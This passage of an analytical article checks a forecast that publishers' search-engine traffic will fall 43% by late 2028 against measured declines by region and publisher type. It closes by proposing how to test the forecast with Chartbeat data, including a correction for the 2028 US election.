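| Similarweb, organic search, 50 US sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | 42% | 24% |
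| AOP, eight UK groups | Q1 to Q2 2025 | 7.1% | 26% |
| Reuters Institute forecast | Late 2025 to late 2028 | 43% | 17% |

Every measured rate is faster than the forecast rate. The measurements come from different companies using different methods, so they are unlikely to share the same error, but only the data on North American shares start at the time of the survey.

North American publishers are very probably below the path, with less search traffic than a steady fall to −43% would leave them. The evidence is weaker for Europe, where most respondents work. If each European region's share fell steadily over the year to the third quarter of 2026, search would be at 75 to 81 on the forecast's scale, also below the path. But Northern Europe's share was already 15% in the first quarter of 2026. If it was at that level when the executives answered, its later share of 13% would put the region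 at 87, exactly on the path. Latin America is close to the path, and Africa is well above it.

Publishers of guides, technology coverage and consumer advice are probably further below the path than general news publishers, judging by the AOP's and Ziff Davis's results. Small publishers had lost the most by the end of 2025, but Chartbeat hasn't published a breakdown by size for 2026.

The forecast could still come true. If worldwide search traffic was at about 71 in July 2026, it would have to fall by only 9% a year, its average rate of decline between May 2023 and November 2025, to reach 57 in late 2028. If it kept falling by 40% a year instead, it would end at about 22, and only the fifth of respondents who expected to lose more than 75% would have been close.

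### What would settle it in late 2028

The best test would compare page views from search engines in December 2025 and December 2028 for one fixed group of news sites. It should count clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode as search, and either leave out Discover or report it separately. Chartbeat could do this with the sites that remain its clients throughout. It should also report how many other sites closed, because leaving out the worst-hit sites would make the fall look smaller.

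The result should include both the change in total traffic and the average of the sites' percentage changes, with each site counted equally. That average is the figure to compare with the forecast of −43%, because the survey also counted every answer equally. A European average would be fairer still, given where the respondents work.

The United States holds a presidential election on 7 November 2028, almost exactly three years after the survey, so comparing search traffic in November 2025 and November 2028 could make the fall look smaller than it was. December may also be affected, since search traffic seems to have stayed high for weeks after the 2024 election. Chartbeat could check for this by repeating the comparison for the first quarters of 2026 and 2029.
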